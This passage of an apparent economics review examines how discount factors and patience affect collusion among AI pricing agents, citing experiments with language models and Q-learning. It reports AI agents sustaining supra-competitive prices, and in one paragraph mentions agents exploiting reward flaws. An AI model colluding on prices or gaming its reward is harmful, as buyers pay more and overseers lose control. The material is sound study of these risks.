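| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 27% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24% | 94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 50% | 60% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the last four as chat models. They conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives, while chat models often cooperate when it isn't in their interest. The averages support this. Both groups donated about 86% of the time at a δ of 0.99, but at 0.1 the reasoning models donated 14% of the time and the chat models 50%. But the division isn't clean, because Kimi K2 responded only weakly to the stated δ and two of the chat models responded strongly. GPT-4o mini ignored δ, much as it ignored the stated chance that the match would end when it played in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournament.

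At a stated δ of 0.5, also above the threshold, DeepSeek's non-thinking mode donated 90% of the time. A sample explanation from the thinking mode at a δ of 0.1 was that the future loss from a bad reputation was worth less than the 1 unit saved by not donating. This is correct, because at that δ, 5 units a round later are worth only 0.5 units now.

Patience had no such effect when agents couldn't learn about each other's past behaviour. Without the public messages, none of the four reasoning models ever donated, even at a δ of 0.99. This also fits the theory, since nobody could punish a refusal.

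The experiment is small, with five runs per condition and four donation decisions per agent in each run. The standard prompts included information about the game's equilibria, which may have helped the models reach the predicted answer. Few principals would give a pricing agent a numerical discount factor. They would more likely tell it to maximise this quarter's profit, or just profit.

*SODE* tested a less technical instruction, a reminder in the prompt that the best move for a single round may not give the highest total score over the whole game. The models played 30-round prisoner's dilemmas against programmed opponents, some of which rewarded cooperation while others exploited it. A model playing for a high total score should cooperate more with the opponents that reward cooperation.

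Without the reminder, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B cooperated 53 percentage points more with generous opponents than with exploitative ones. With the reminder, it kept cooperating with generous opponents, and the gap grew to 80 points. Its cooperation with exploitative opponents collapsed quickly with or without the reminder. The instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B did not improve with the reminder.

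Qwen's written reasoning suggests why the reminder helped. The model often calculated the expected payoff of only one round. If the opponent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, so defecting always looks better. Ignoring later rounds has the same effect as a δ of zero, though nobody had told the model to be myopic. An agent can therefore be impatient because of how it calculates its move, even if its stated goal is total profit.

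### The discount factor in a learning algorithm

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from rewards, and its designer usually has to choose a discount factor. Economists who study pricing algorithms have mostly used a simple method called Q-learning. The agent keeps a table with an estimate of its discounted future profit for each price it could charge in each situation. After each round, it moves the estimate for the price it just charged towards

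this round's profit + δ × the highest estimate for the new situation.

Usually the agent charges the price with the highest estimate, but sometimes it explores by trying another at random.

In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) trained pairs of Q-learning agents for a million rounds each. The agents sold similar but not identical products, chose from 15 prices and remembered the previous round's prices. The table shows their average profit on a scale where 0 is the competitive level and 1 is the monopoly level.

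| δ used in training | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit on the scale | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

With a second learning algorithm and only five prices, the average rose from −0.03 at a δ of 0.1 to 0.56 at 0.9.

The agents' profits rise with δ, as the theory predicts, but not at the threshold it predicts. In this market, each firm earns 0.338 per round at the monopoly price (C) and 0.223 in a price war (P), and a firm that undercuts the monopoly price earns 0.412 (D). By the threshold formula (D − C)/(D − P), two firms that use a grim trigger can sustain the monopoly price if δ is at least 0.39. But the agents' profits barely rise between δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, and even at 0.95 they stay well below the monopoly level.

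The discount factor δ affects how agents learn as well as how patient they are. Xu and Zhao (2026), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, study Q-learning agents that don't remember past prices and so can't punish a defection. If δ measured only patience, it would not affect which prices these agents settle on or how fast they get there. Xu and Zhao prove that, with enough exploration, the agents eventually settle on competitive prices whatever their δ. But in simulations, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially as δ rises, so prices can stay high for a very long time.

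The update rule helps explain this. Suppose an agent's highest estimate is 10 and it tries a price that earns nothing. The rule moves the estimate for that price towards 9.5 if δ is 0.95, but towards 1 if δ is 0.1. So a high δ makes bad prices look almost as good as the best one.

Random trials repeatedly inflate the agents' estimates of what low prices earn. An agent that then undercuts its rival earns less than it estimated and abandons the low price, and both agents return to higher prices. When Xu and Zhao stopped at least one agent from trying unprofitable prices, competition emerged within a manageable time.

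These results fit a distinction in *Learning to Charge More* (2025) between genuine collusion, in which rewards and punishments sustain the high prices, and spurious collusion, in which the algorithms have merely failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable. A higher δ can produce either kind.

Some of the collusion in Eschenbaum and Meylahn's simulations looks genuine. They mapped how each pair of agents would respond to every possible pair of prices. In the most profitable runs at a δ of 0.95, nearly every starting pair led back to the agents' usual prices through one particular intermediate pair. Agents that punish a deviation before returning to high prices would produce this pattern. But Eschenbaum and Meylahn caution that the pattern can have other causes, such as an arbitrary response that the agents never had reason to correct.

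The usual training values also make no sense as time preferences. Frick (2026) points out in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* that with half-hour rounds, a δ of 0.99 makes profit a year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of profit now. Designers can't move δ much closer to 1, because the estimates in the table would become very large and cause numerical problems.

Frick instead uses a newer type of algorithm that maximises average profit per round over the long run. It has no discount factor, so profit counts equally whenever it arrives and the agents' objective is as patient as possible. These agents can reach collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, compared with about a million for Q-learning. If a round lasts an hour, that is about six years compared with more than a century.

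Even so, the agents learned punishments that made a one-round deviation unprofitable in only 36% of the simulations. When prices were high without such punishments, a deviation typically gained only hundredths of a percent, so the agents had little to learn from. A patient objective therefore doesn't guarantee that agents will learn to punish deviations.

These results may have little bearing on the software that firms use today. Bichler and colleagues note that there is little evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set real prices.

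### Training on near-term results

A designer can also try to train an agent to be myopic. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later, so the agent may learn long plans that exploit flaws in the reward. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", proposes training the agent only on the reward for its next action. To keep the agent useful for long tasks, that reward includes an overseer's approval, which can reflect the action's expected long-term effects but not its actual ones.

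Whether such an agent would collude depends on what the overseer approves of. If the reward is just the current round's profit, an agent in the benchmark market learns to undercut. But an overseer who expects undercutting to start a price war might score each price by its immediate profit plus a forecast of later profits, discounted by the overseer's own δ. With two sellers and an equal split, the agent then learns to comply if that δ is above the usual threshold of 0.5, even though the agent plans only one step ahead.

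Myopic training also doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour in a new setting. A language model's earlier training data may have covered cartels and price wars, and the model may later be prompted to maximise total profit. The one-sentence reminder in SODE lengthened Qwen's effective horizon without retraining. Qwen hadn't received MONA-style training, so this shows only that a short horizon can be easy to change when it comes from a model's habits of reasoning. A principal that relies on trained myopia to prevent collusion should test the agent in repeated pricing games with prompts that emphasise future profits.

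### Time preferences measured in language models

Models also show time preferences when nobody specifies a horizon. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) measured them with a standard questionnaire that offers a choice between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. In the usual formula for such choices, a reward D days away is worth 1/(1 + kD) of its face value. The human comparison group had a k of about 0.013, and the models' values were between a third and an eighth of that. At those rates, $100 in 30 days is worth about $72 now to the humans and $88 to $95 to the models.

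When Rios-Sialer and colleagues had the models reason step by step, one with 4 billion parameters became more impatient and one with 8 billion became more patient. A consistent decision-maker should choose the later reward more often when the premium for waiting is higher or the delay is shorter. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), most of the models tested, including several reasoning models, didn't show this pattern. A single discount rate may therefore be a poor description of how they choose.

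Rios-Sialer and colleagues also tested whether models consider a stated deadline. The models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the first option could pay out in time. The smaller Qwen model that they studied in detail chose the ten-year option about half the time, depending mostly on which option came first in the prompt. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude family, got 95% to 100% right. The smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

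Altering a model's internal activations may also change its patience. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed vector to the Qwen model's activations, which multiplied its odds of preferring a long-term answer to a short-term one by about 3.4. They call the evidence suggestive, and the model's writing got worse when they made the vector even stronger.

These preferences are too weak to explain why a fast pricing agent would defect. Even the humans' k of 0.013 reduces the value of profit one minute away by only about a thousandth of a percent. The preferences could matter in slow markets such as yearly tenders, where a model that applied its measured rate would value next year's profit at roughly 39% to 63% of this year's. But an instruction to maximise total profit might override that preference.

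### Choosing an impatient agent on purpose

A principal can gain by making its agent impatient, because an impatient agent needs a larger share. The following example illustrates this using the minimum share and is not a published result.

Suppose two principals each choose a δ for their agent, and each can see the other's choice and knows that it is final. Each agent claims its minimum share, 1 − δ. If the claims add up to 1 or less, the agents collude and split the remainder equally. Otherwise, they compete and earn nothing. The table shows a principal's share when each can choose a δ of 0.9 or 0.3.

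| Own agent's δ | Rival's agent has a δ of 0.9 | Rival's agent has a δ of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 50% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 80% | 0% |

Each principal would like to be the only one with an impatient agent. A principal that chooses first can pick an agent with a discount factor of 0.3, and its rival then does best to pick 0.9 and accept 20% of the monopoly profit. If they choose at the same time, they may both pick 0.3 and get nothing. In one equilibrium, each picks the impatient agent with a probability of 60%. Collusion then fails 36% of the time, and each principal expects 32% of the monopoly profit, less than the 50% it would get if both agents were patient.

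If the principals can choose any discount factor δ for their agents, they play a version of the Nash demand game, in which two players each demand a share of a pie and both get nothing if the demands exceed the whole. As long as the agents' claims total less than the whole pie, either principal gains by making its agent slightly less patient. The two discount factors therefore sum to exactly 1 in every equilibrium with collusion. The agents are then only just patient enough to collude, so any new risk to the relationship would end their collusion.

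Economists call this kind of commitment strategic delegation. In models from the 1980s by John Vickers and by Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, an owner rewards a manager for sales as well as profit. When firms compete by choosing quantities, this makes the manager produce more, and rivals respond by producing less. An owner here might tie a manager's pay to the current stock price for the same kind of reason. Stein described such pay as a cause of short-sighted management, but it could also make the manager harder to satisfy with a small share.

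The strategy works only if the rival believes that the agent is impatient, and a principal with a patient agent has every reason to claim the same. The principal could let its rival query a frozen copy of the agent, as Eschenbaum and Meylahn propose for regulators. But the rival would then have to verify that the copy matches the agent actually setting prices, a problem they also raise for regulators.

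Slightly reducing an agent's patience can also backfire if the agents bargain, because it weakens that agent's position. In Andersson's model, if both agents have a δ of 0.9 and the rival makes the offer, a principal gains only by cutting its own agent's δ below 0.53.

Pricing algorithms update so often that such a low δ would damage the agent's other decisions. With one-minute rounds, an agent with a δ of 0.3 gives profit five minutes away a weight of only 0.2%. It would place almost no value on keeping a customer who might return tomorrow.

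A principal could avoid this damage by keeping its agent patient and instructing it to undercut whenever its share falls below 70%. If the rival believes the instruction is fixed, the instruction has the same effect as real impatience. For AI agents, a direct instruction therefore seems a better bargaining tool than a short horizon, although two principals who both give such instructions can still make incompatible demands.

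### Will AI agents be equally patient?

One argument against lasting collusion among AI agents is that their different goals and horizons would break up the group. Zhu and colleagues' experiment gives this some support. At a stated δ of 0.1, the models' donation rates ranged from 0% to 100%, so even agents with identical instructions may act as if they had different horizons.

Models also differ in how well they look ahead. *EconEvals* (2025) had models set prices for 100 rounds while demand shifted in predictable ways. In 10 of the 12 easiest versions of the task, Gemini 3 Pro Preview closely anticipated the shifts, while GPT-5 adapted much less well. This is a difference in skill rather than patience, but the threat of a price war won't deter an agent that can't foresee one.

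But if the members can adjust their shares, the main danger is a myopic member rather than differences in patience as such.

The opposing argument is that AI agents will be unusually alike, because many sellers will rely on the same few models or pricing tools. Suppose one in ten agent designs is myopic. Five sellers that choose designs independently have a 59% chance of having no myopic agent among them. If all five use the same design, that chance rises to 90%. The average agent is no more patient in the second case, but the myopic agents are concentrated in fewer groups.

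Shared training doesn't ensure equal patience. DeepSeek's thinking mode went from never donating to always donating when only the stated δ changed, so two copies of the same model with different prompts can have very different horizons.

Equal patience does not ensure collusion either. Eschenbaum and Meylahn took agents that had all trained with the same algorithm and a discount factor of 0.95, and paired them with partners from other training runs. Each agent had learned to respond to one particular partner, and average profit fell from 0.65 to 0.14 on the study's scale. Language models may adapt better to a new partner because they can reason about its behaviour or communicate with it.

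Advanced agents may also develop long-run goals of their own, which would make them all similarly patient, with a δ close to 1. But patience sustains collusion only if the agent's goal depends on the group's future profits. An agent that wants money now for a distant purpose may defect even if it is very patient about that purpose.

Agents that reprice every few minutes will probably have similar patience by default. Differences in interest rates have almost no effect over such short intervals, and most principals will probably ask for profit without specifying a time horizon. Large differences in patience would then come mainly from principals who set short performance windows or firm deadlines, and from models that calculate only one round ahead.

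## Experiments that pair patient and myopic AI agents

Only one published experiment seems to have put a patient and a myopic AI agent in the same market to see whether they collude. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that the pair charged about 10% above the competitive price, compared with 22% for two patient agents. They conclude that differences in time horizon disrupt collusion. The price difference is clear, but their design can't separate the effect of unequal patience from the effect of less patience overall.

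### The market and the agents

Two sellers with a unit cost of 1 set their prices at the same time in each round. If they charge p₁ and p₂, the first one sells

exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − p₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1]

units, where the final 1 represents customers who buy from neither seller. The one-shot equilibrium price is 1.47, and the sellers' joint profit is highest at 1.92. Undercutting wins only some of the rival's customers, unlike in the benchmark market. When both sellers charge 1.80, one that cuts its price to 1.78 sells only about 5% more.

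The agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The prompt told each agent to maximise its discounted profit and stated its unit cost and its δ, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a myopic one. It also listed both sellers' prices and the agent's own sales and profits for up to 100 past rounds, but didn't reveal the demand function. In every round, the agent chose a price, explained it and wrote a plan for future rounds, which the next prompt repeated.

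Keppo and colleagues ran each pairing ten times. They treated prices as converged once the two sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row. They ended the game at that point or after 1,000 rounds. Competitive prices can meet this rule as easily as collusive ones.

| Pair | Average price | Increase over the competitive price | Rounds to convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
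| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% | 195 |
| One patient, one myopic | 1.62 | 10% | 141 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.47 | 0% | 159 |

Standard deviations of prices between runs were below 0.03, so the drop from 1.80 to 1.62 is very unlikely to be due to chance. At these prices, two patient sellers earn about 90% of the extra profit that a full monopoly would bring them, and the mixed pair earns about half.

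The mixed pair's price is higher than theory predicts. Keppo and colleagues base their prediction on a simplified grim-trigger model, in which the less patient seller limits how high a price the pair can sustain. A seller with a δ of zero would undercut any price above the competitive one, so the model predicts no price increase for the mixed pair.

### A difference in patience or a lower average

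Replacing one patient agent with a myopic one makes the two discount factors unequal, but it also lowers their average from 0.95 to 0.475 and the smaller of the two from 0.95 to 0. Any of these changes could have reduced the price.

In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues found that Q-learning agents collude less when all of them become less patient. Keppo and colleagues present their own finding as a separate mechanism, in which "diversity in strategic horizons itself disrupts coordination". But an average δ of 0.475 is slightly too low for collusion in the benchmark market, even if both sellers share that δ. When Eschenbaum and Meylahn trained pairs of Q-learning agents with a shared δ, average profit on the collusion scale fell from 0.65 at a δ of 0.95 to 0.20 at a δ of 0.1. Lower patience can therefore cause a large drop even when both agents are equally patient.

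The comparison with two myopic agents also counts against diversity as the cause, because they have identical horizons and still set lower prices than the mixed pair. The mixed pair's price of 1.62 is close to 1.64, the midpoint between the myopic pair's price and the patient pair's. If price rose in a straight line with average patience, only the difference of 0.02 would be left for diversity to explain.

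The price may not rise linearly with δ. In Zhu and colleagues' donation game, where all agents shared one δ, some models cooperated almost as often at 0.5 as at 0.99. If DeepSeek's pricing agents also treat 0.475 much like 0.95, two agents with that δ would charge close to 1.80, and the lower average δ couldn't explain the drop in price. Keppo and colleagues write that outcomes vary monotonically with the stated δ, but they report results only for 0 and 0.95.

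The missing test would keep the average discount factor fixed and change only the spread, for example by comparing a pair at 0.95 and 0.45 with a pair at 0.70 and 0.70. If a difference in patience itself disrupts collusion, the unequal pair should charge less. The incentive constraints alone predict no difference in price, because every agent in both pairs exceeds the discount factor of 0.39 that a seller in this market needs to sustain the monopoly price with a grim trigger. A third pair, with both agents at 0.45, would show whether the less patient agent limits how much a pair can collude.

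The experimenters could test the incentive constraints directly by comparing a pair of agents with discount factors (δ) of 0.95 and 0.05 to a pair with 0.50 each. The equal pair could still sustain the monopoly price of 1.92. In the unequal pair, the agent with a δ of 0.05 would undercut any common price above about 1.54. These tests should be feasible, since the three patience conditions took about 238 hours of computing in total.

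### Who earned more in the mixed pair

In the mixed run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the patient agent settled at an average price of 1.653 and the myopic one at 1.602. The demand function gives the sales and profits at those prices, as well as each agent's best one-round reply, which is the price that would earn it the most that round if the other kept its price.

| | Patient agent | Myopic agent |
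|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.653 | 1.602 |
| Units sold per round | 0.404 | 0.495 |
| Profit per round | 0.264 | 0.298 |
| Best one-round reply | 1.529 | 1.551 |
| Profit from that reply | 0.279 | 0.301 |

The myopic agent made 55% of the sales and 53% of the profit. Both agents earned more than the 0.223 each would have earned at the competitive price, but the myopic agent's gain over that amount was almost twice its patient partner's.

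The myopic agent undercut its partner all along, so its larger share wasn't a concession to prevent undercutting. The prices still counted as converged because they differed by only about 3%.

### Collusion, price leadership or imperfect myopia

The mixed pair's prices probably don't reflect collusion in the usual sense, because the threat of retaliation doesn't deter an agent that follows an instruction to ignore the future.

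Price leadership explains most of the increase, because a myopic seller's best reply rises with its rival's price. In this market, a leader earns the most by charging about 1.64, and a perfectly myopic rival replies with 1.54. The average of the two is 8% above the competitive price. A seller with a δ of at least about 0.52 would rather keep leading than take a one-round gain and return to competition.

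The patient agent's price of 1.653 is very close to the leader's best price. If its partner had chosen the best myopic reply, 1.551, the average price would have been 1.60 instead of 1.63. The patient agent's high price and a purely myopic reply to it therefore account for about five sixths of the increase in this run.

The rest arises because the myopic agent charged 0.05 more than its best reply. This reduced its own profit by less than 1%, a loss that would be hard to notice without knowing the demand function, but raised the patient agent's profit by 11%. The pricing error is within the 5% margin that Keppo and colleagues accepted as correct when they checked that the model could solve one-round problems.

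The prompt may have contributed to the mistake, since even the myopic agent was instructed to plan for future rounds. The agent may also have followed a rule of thumb. Early in the game, it wrote that it would consider pricing slightly below its rival if the rival raised its price. Two agents that follow such a rule would push each other's prices down, which could explain why two myopic agents ended up at 1.47. A patient agent that stays near 1.65 would stop the decline.

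It is less clear that the patient agent was leading on purpose. Its stated reason for charging 1.65 was to avoid a price war with a rival charging around 1.60. Researchers could replace the myopic agent with a program that always makes the best one-round reply and see whether the patient agent still charges about 1.65. They could also pair the myopic agent with a program that always charges 1.65. If the myopic agent still chose 1.60, concern about its rival's future behaviour couldn't be the reason.

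The usual test for collusion is to force one seller to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates, but a matching cut may be an ordinary best reply rather than punishment. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, applied this test to Q-learning agents in a version of the same market. When the agents could see each other's prices, best replies accounted for a third to a half of what looked like punishment. The same problem would arise in the mixed pair. If the patient agent cut its price to 1.53, a perfectly myopic partner would lower its own from 1.55 to 1.50 only because that had become its most profitable price.

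### GPT-5-mini

Keppo and colleagues repeated the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, using five runs per pair. The last column of the table shows what profit would be if both sellers charged the average price, on a scale where 0 is profit at the competitive price and 1 is profit at the monopoly price.

| Pair | Average price | Change from the competitive price | Profit on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
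| Two patient agents | 2.31 | +57% | 0.14 |
| One patient, one myopic | 2.00 | +36% | 0.96 |
| Two myopic agents | 1.05 | −29% | −1.75 |

The mixed pair again charged less than the patient pair, so Keppo and colleagues see the same pattern here. But the two patient agents charged well above the monopoly price of 1.92 and lost so many sales that they earned little more than under competition, while the mixed pair earned almost the full monopoly profit. Replacing a patient agent with a myopic one therefore lowered the price for buyers but made collusion more profitable for the pair.

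The myopic agents also weren't maximising their immediate profit. When two of them charged 1.05, either could have earned about three and a half times as much that round by raising its price to 1.33. If both agents in the mixed pair were charging 2.00, the myopic one could have earned about 30% more by cutting its price to 1.69. For GPT-5-mini, a stated δ of zero may work more as a cue to compete hard than as an objective to optimise.

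A direct instruction not to collude had a larger effect on prices than changing δ. It lowered the mixed pair's price from 2.00 to 1.05 and the patient pair's from 2.31 to 1.04. These prices are so close to cost that the agents again gave up profit they could have earned immediately.

### Other ways to weaken collusion

Keppo and colleagues also varied model size in the DeepSeek market, which gives a sense of how large the effect of patience is. Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version barely changed the result when both had a δ of 0.95. Prices averaged 1.78, though they took 458 rounds to converge. In the run described in detail, the larger model ended up charging about 1.75 and the smaller one about 1.80. The gap was the same size in the mixed-patience run, so steady slight undercutting doesn't by itself show that an agent is impatient.

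Prices fell more, to 7% above the competitive level, when one patient agent couldn't see its rival's past prices. They were 8% above that level when a patient language model faced a Q-learning agent that also had a δ of 0.95 and kept learning during the game. A partner that doesn't respond to attempts at coordination can therefore reduce prices about as much as a myopic one.

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient sellers. They report price increases of 36% with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five, but they measure all three against the two-seller competitive price of 1.47. The competitive price falls as sellers enter, and *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) puts it at 1.33 for four sellers in the same type of market. The table instead uses the competitive price for each number of sellers.

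| Patient sellers | Price | Competitive price | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% |

With three sellers, the price matches the monopoly price for a market of that size. With five, prices never converged. The table shows the average of the lowest prices in the final round, so the average seller charged more than 15% above the competitive level, still a larger increase than the mixed pair achieved.

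The five sellers were patient enough to sustain the monopoly price. With a grim trigger, five sellers in this market need a δ of only about 0.62, and these agents had 0.95. They probably did worse than three sellers because they had trouble settling on a common price, and similar trouble could have affected the mixed pair.

### Related experiments

No one appears to have repeated the patience comparison while holding the average fixed. Arslan and colleagues' paper and *Sticky Collusion* (2026) both cite Keppo and colleagues' paper but address other questions.

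Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, gave language models unequal discount factors to study bargaining rather than collusion. A buyer and a seller negotiated a supply contract in up to ten rounds, and both saw each side's discount factor (δ) in the prompt. Pairs agreed in 98% of negotiations when both had a δ of 0.9, and in about 99% when one had 0.9 and the other had 0.7 or 0.4. Unequal pairs also agreed slightly faster. The stated discount factors accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment's design could explain in how the two sides divided the gains.

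Unequal patience therefore doesn't generally stop language models from coordinating. In the human experiment on trade over time, very unequal pairs coordinated more reliably than equally impatient ones. But neither experiment tests whether an agent resists undercutting. Neither side could back out of a supply contract once both had accepted it.

A short-sighted partner doesn't always lower prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, paired a language model with a simple program that raised its price by one step after a round with a sale and lowered it by one step after a round without one. The language model matched the program's price from round three on, and both reached the highest allowed price by round 21. The program's rule gave no weight to future profits, but the way it reacted to sales made high prices easy to reach.

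The language model in the same study kept its price high for about 200 rounds against a learning algorithm that kept pricing one or two steps below it, then lowered it. The algorithm earned 71% of the joint profit. These are single runs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, so being undercut hurts a seller more than in Keppo and colleagues' market. Still, the patient DeepSeek agent might also have lowered its price eventually, since its games with a myopic partner lasted only 141 rounds on average.

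Lee finds a similar split of profits among models that were not told to differ in patience. Four small models from different companies set prices in four-seller markets, all with the same instruction to maximise long-run profit. Google's Gemini tended to set the highest price, and it earned less than the Claude and DeepSeek models that priced slightly below it. Once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five. The patient agent in the mixed pair may therefore earn less simply because it keeps the price up.

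Lee also finds that mixing models doesn't reduce collusion on average. Mixed markets that included Gemini were more collusive than single-model markets of the same models, while those that included Claude were less collusive.

### What this means for mergers

Keppo and colleagues suggest that merger reviews should consider whether a deal would align the firms' algorithms and also their pricing objectives, such as the discount rates they apply to capital. They add that rules that keep firms' time horizons diverse, for example by letting startups compete with large firms, may offer some protection against collusion.

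Their results support a narrower concern, that an acquisition could raise prices by making a myopic seller patient. If an outside firm bought the seller with the myopic agent and gave that agent a δ of 0.95, the average price in the DeepSeek experiment would rise by 11%, from 1.62 to 1.80. If the firm instead bought the other seller and made its patient agent myopic, the price would fall by 9%, to 1.47. Both deals align the sellers' objectives, so a regulator would need to know which objective the new owner will use.

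We can learn little from the experiment about differences in the cost of capital. Even if punishing a defection took a year, a firm that discounts at 27.5% a year would have a δ about twice as high as needed to sustain the monopoly price in this market. A merger that replaces an instruction to maximise immediate profit with one to maximise long-run profit deserves more attention than a merger that brings two firms' discount rates closer together.
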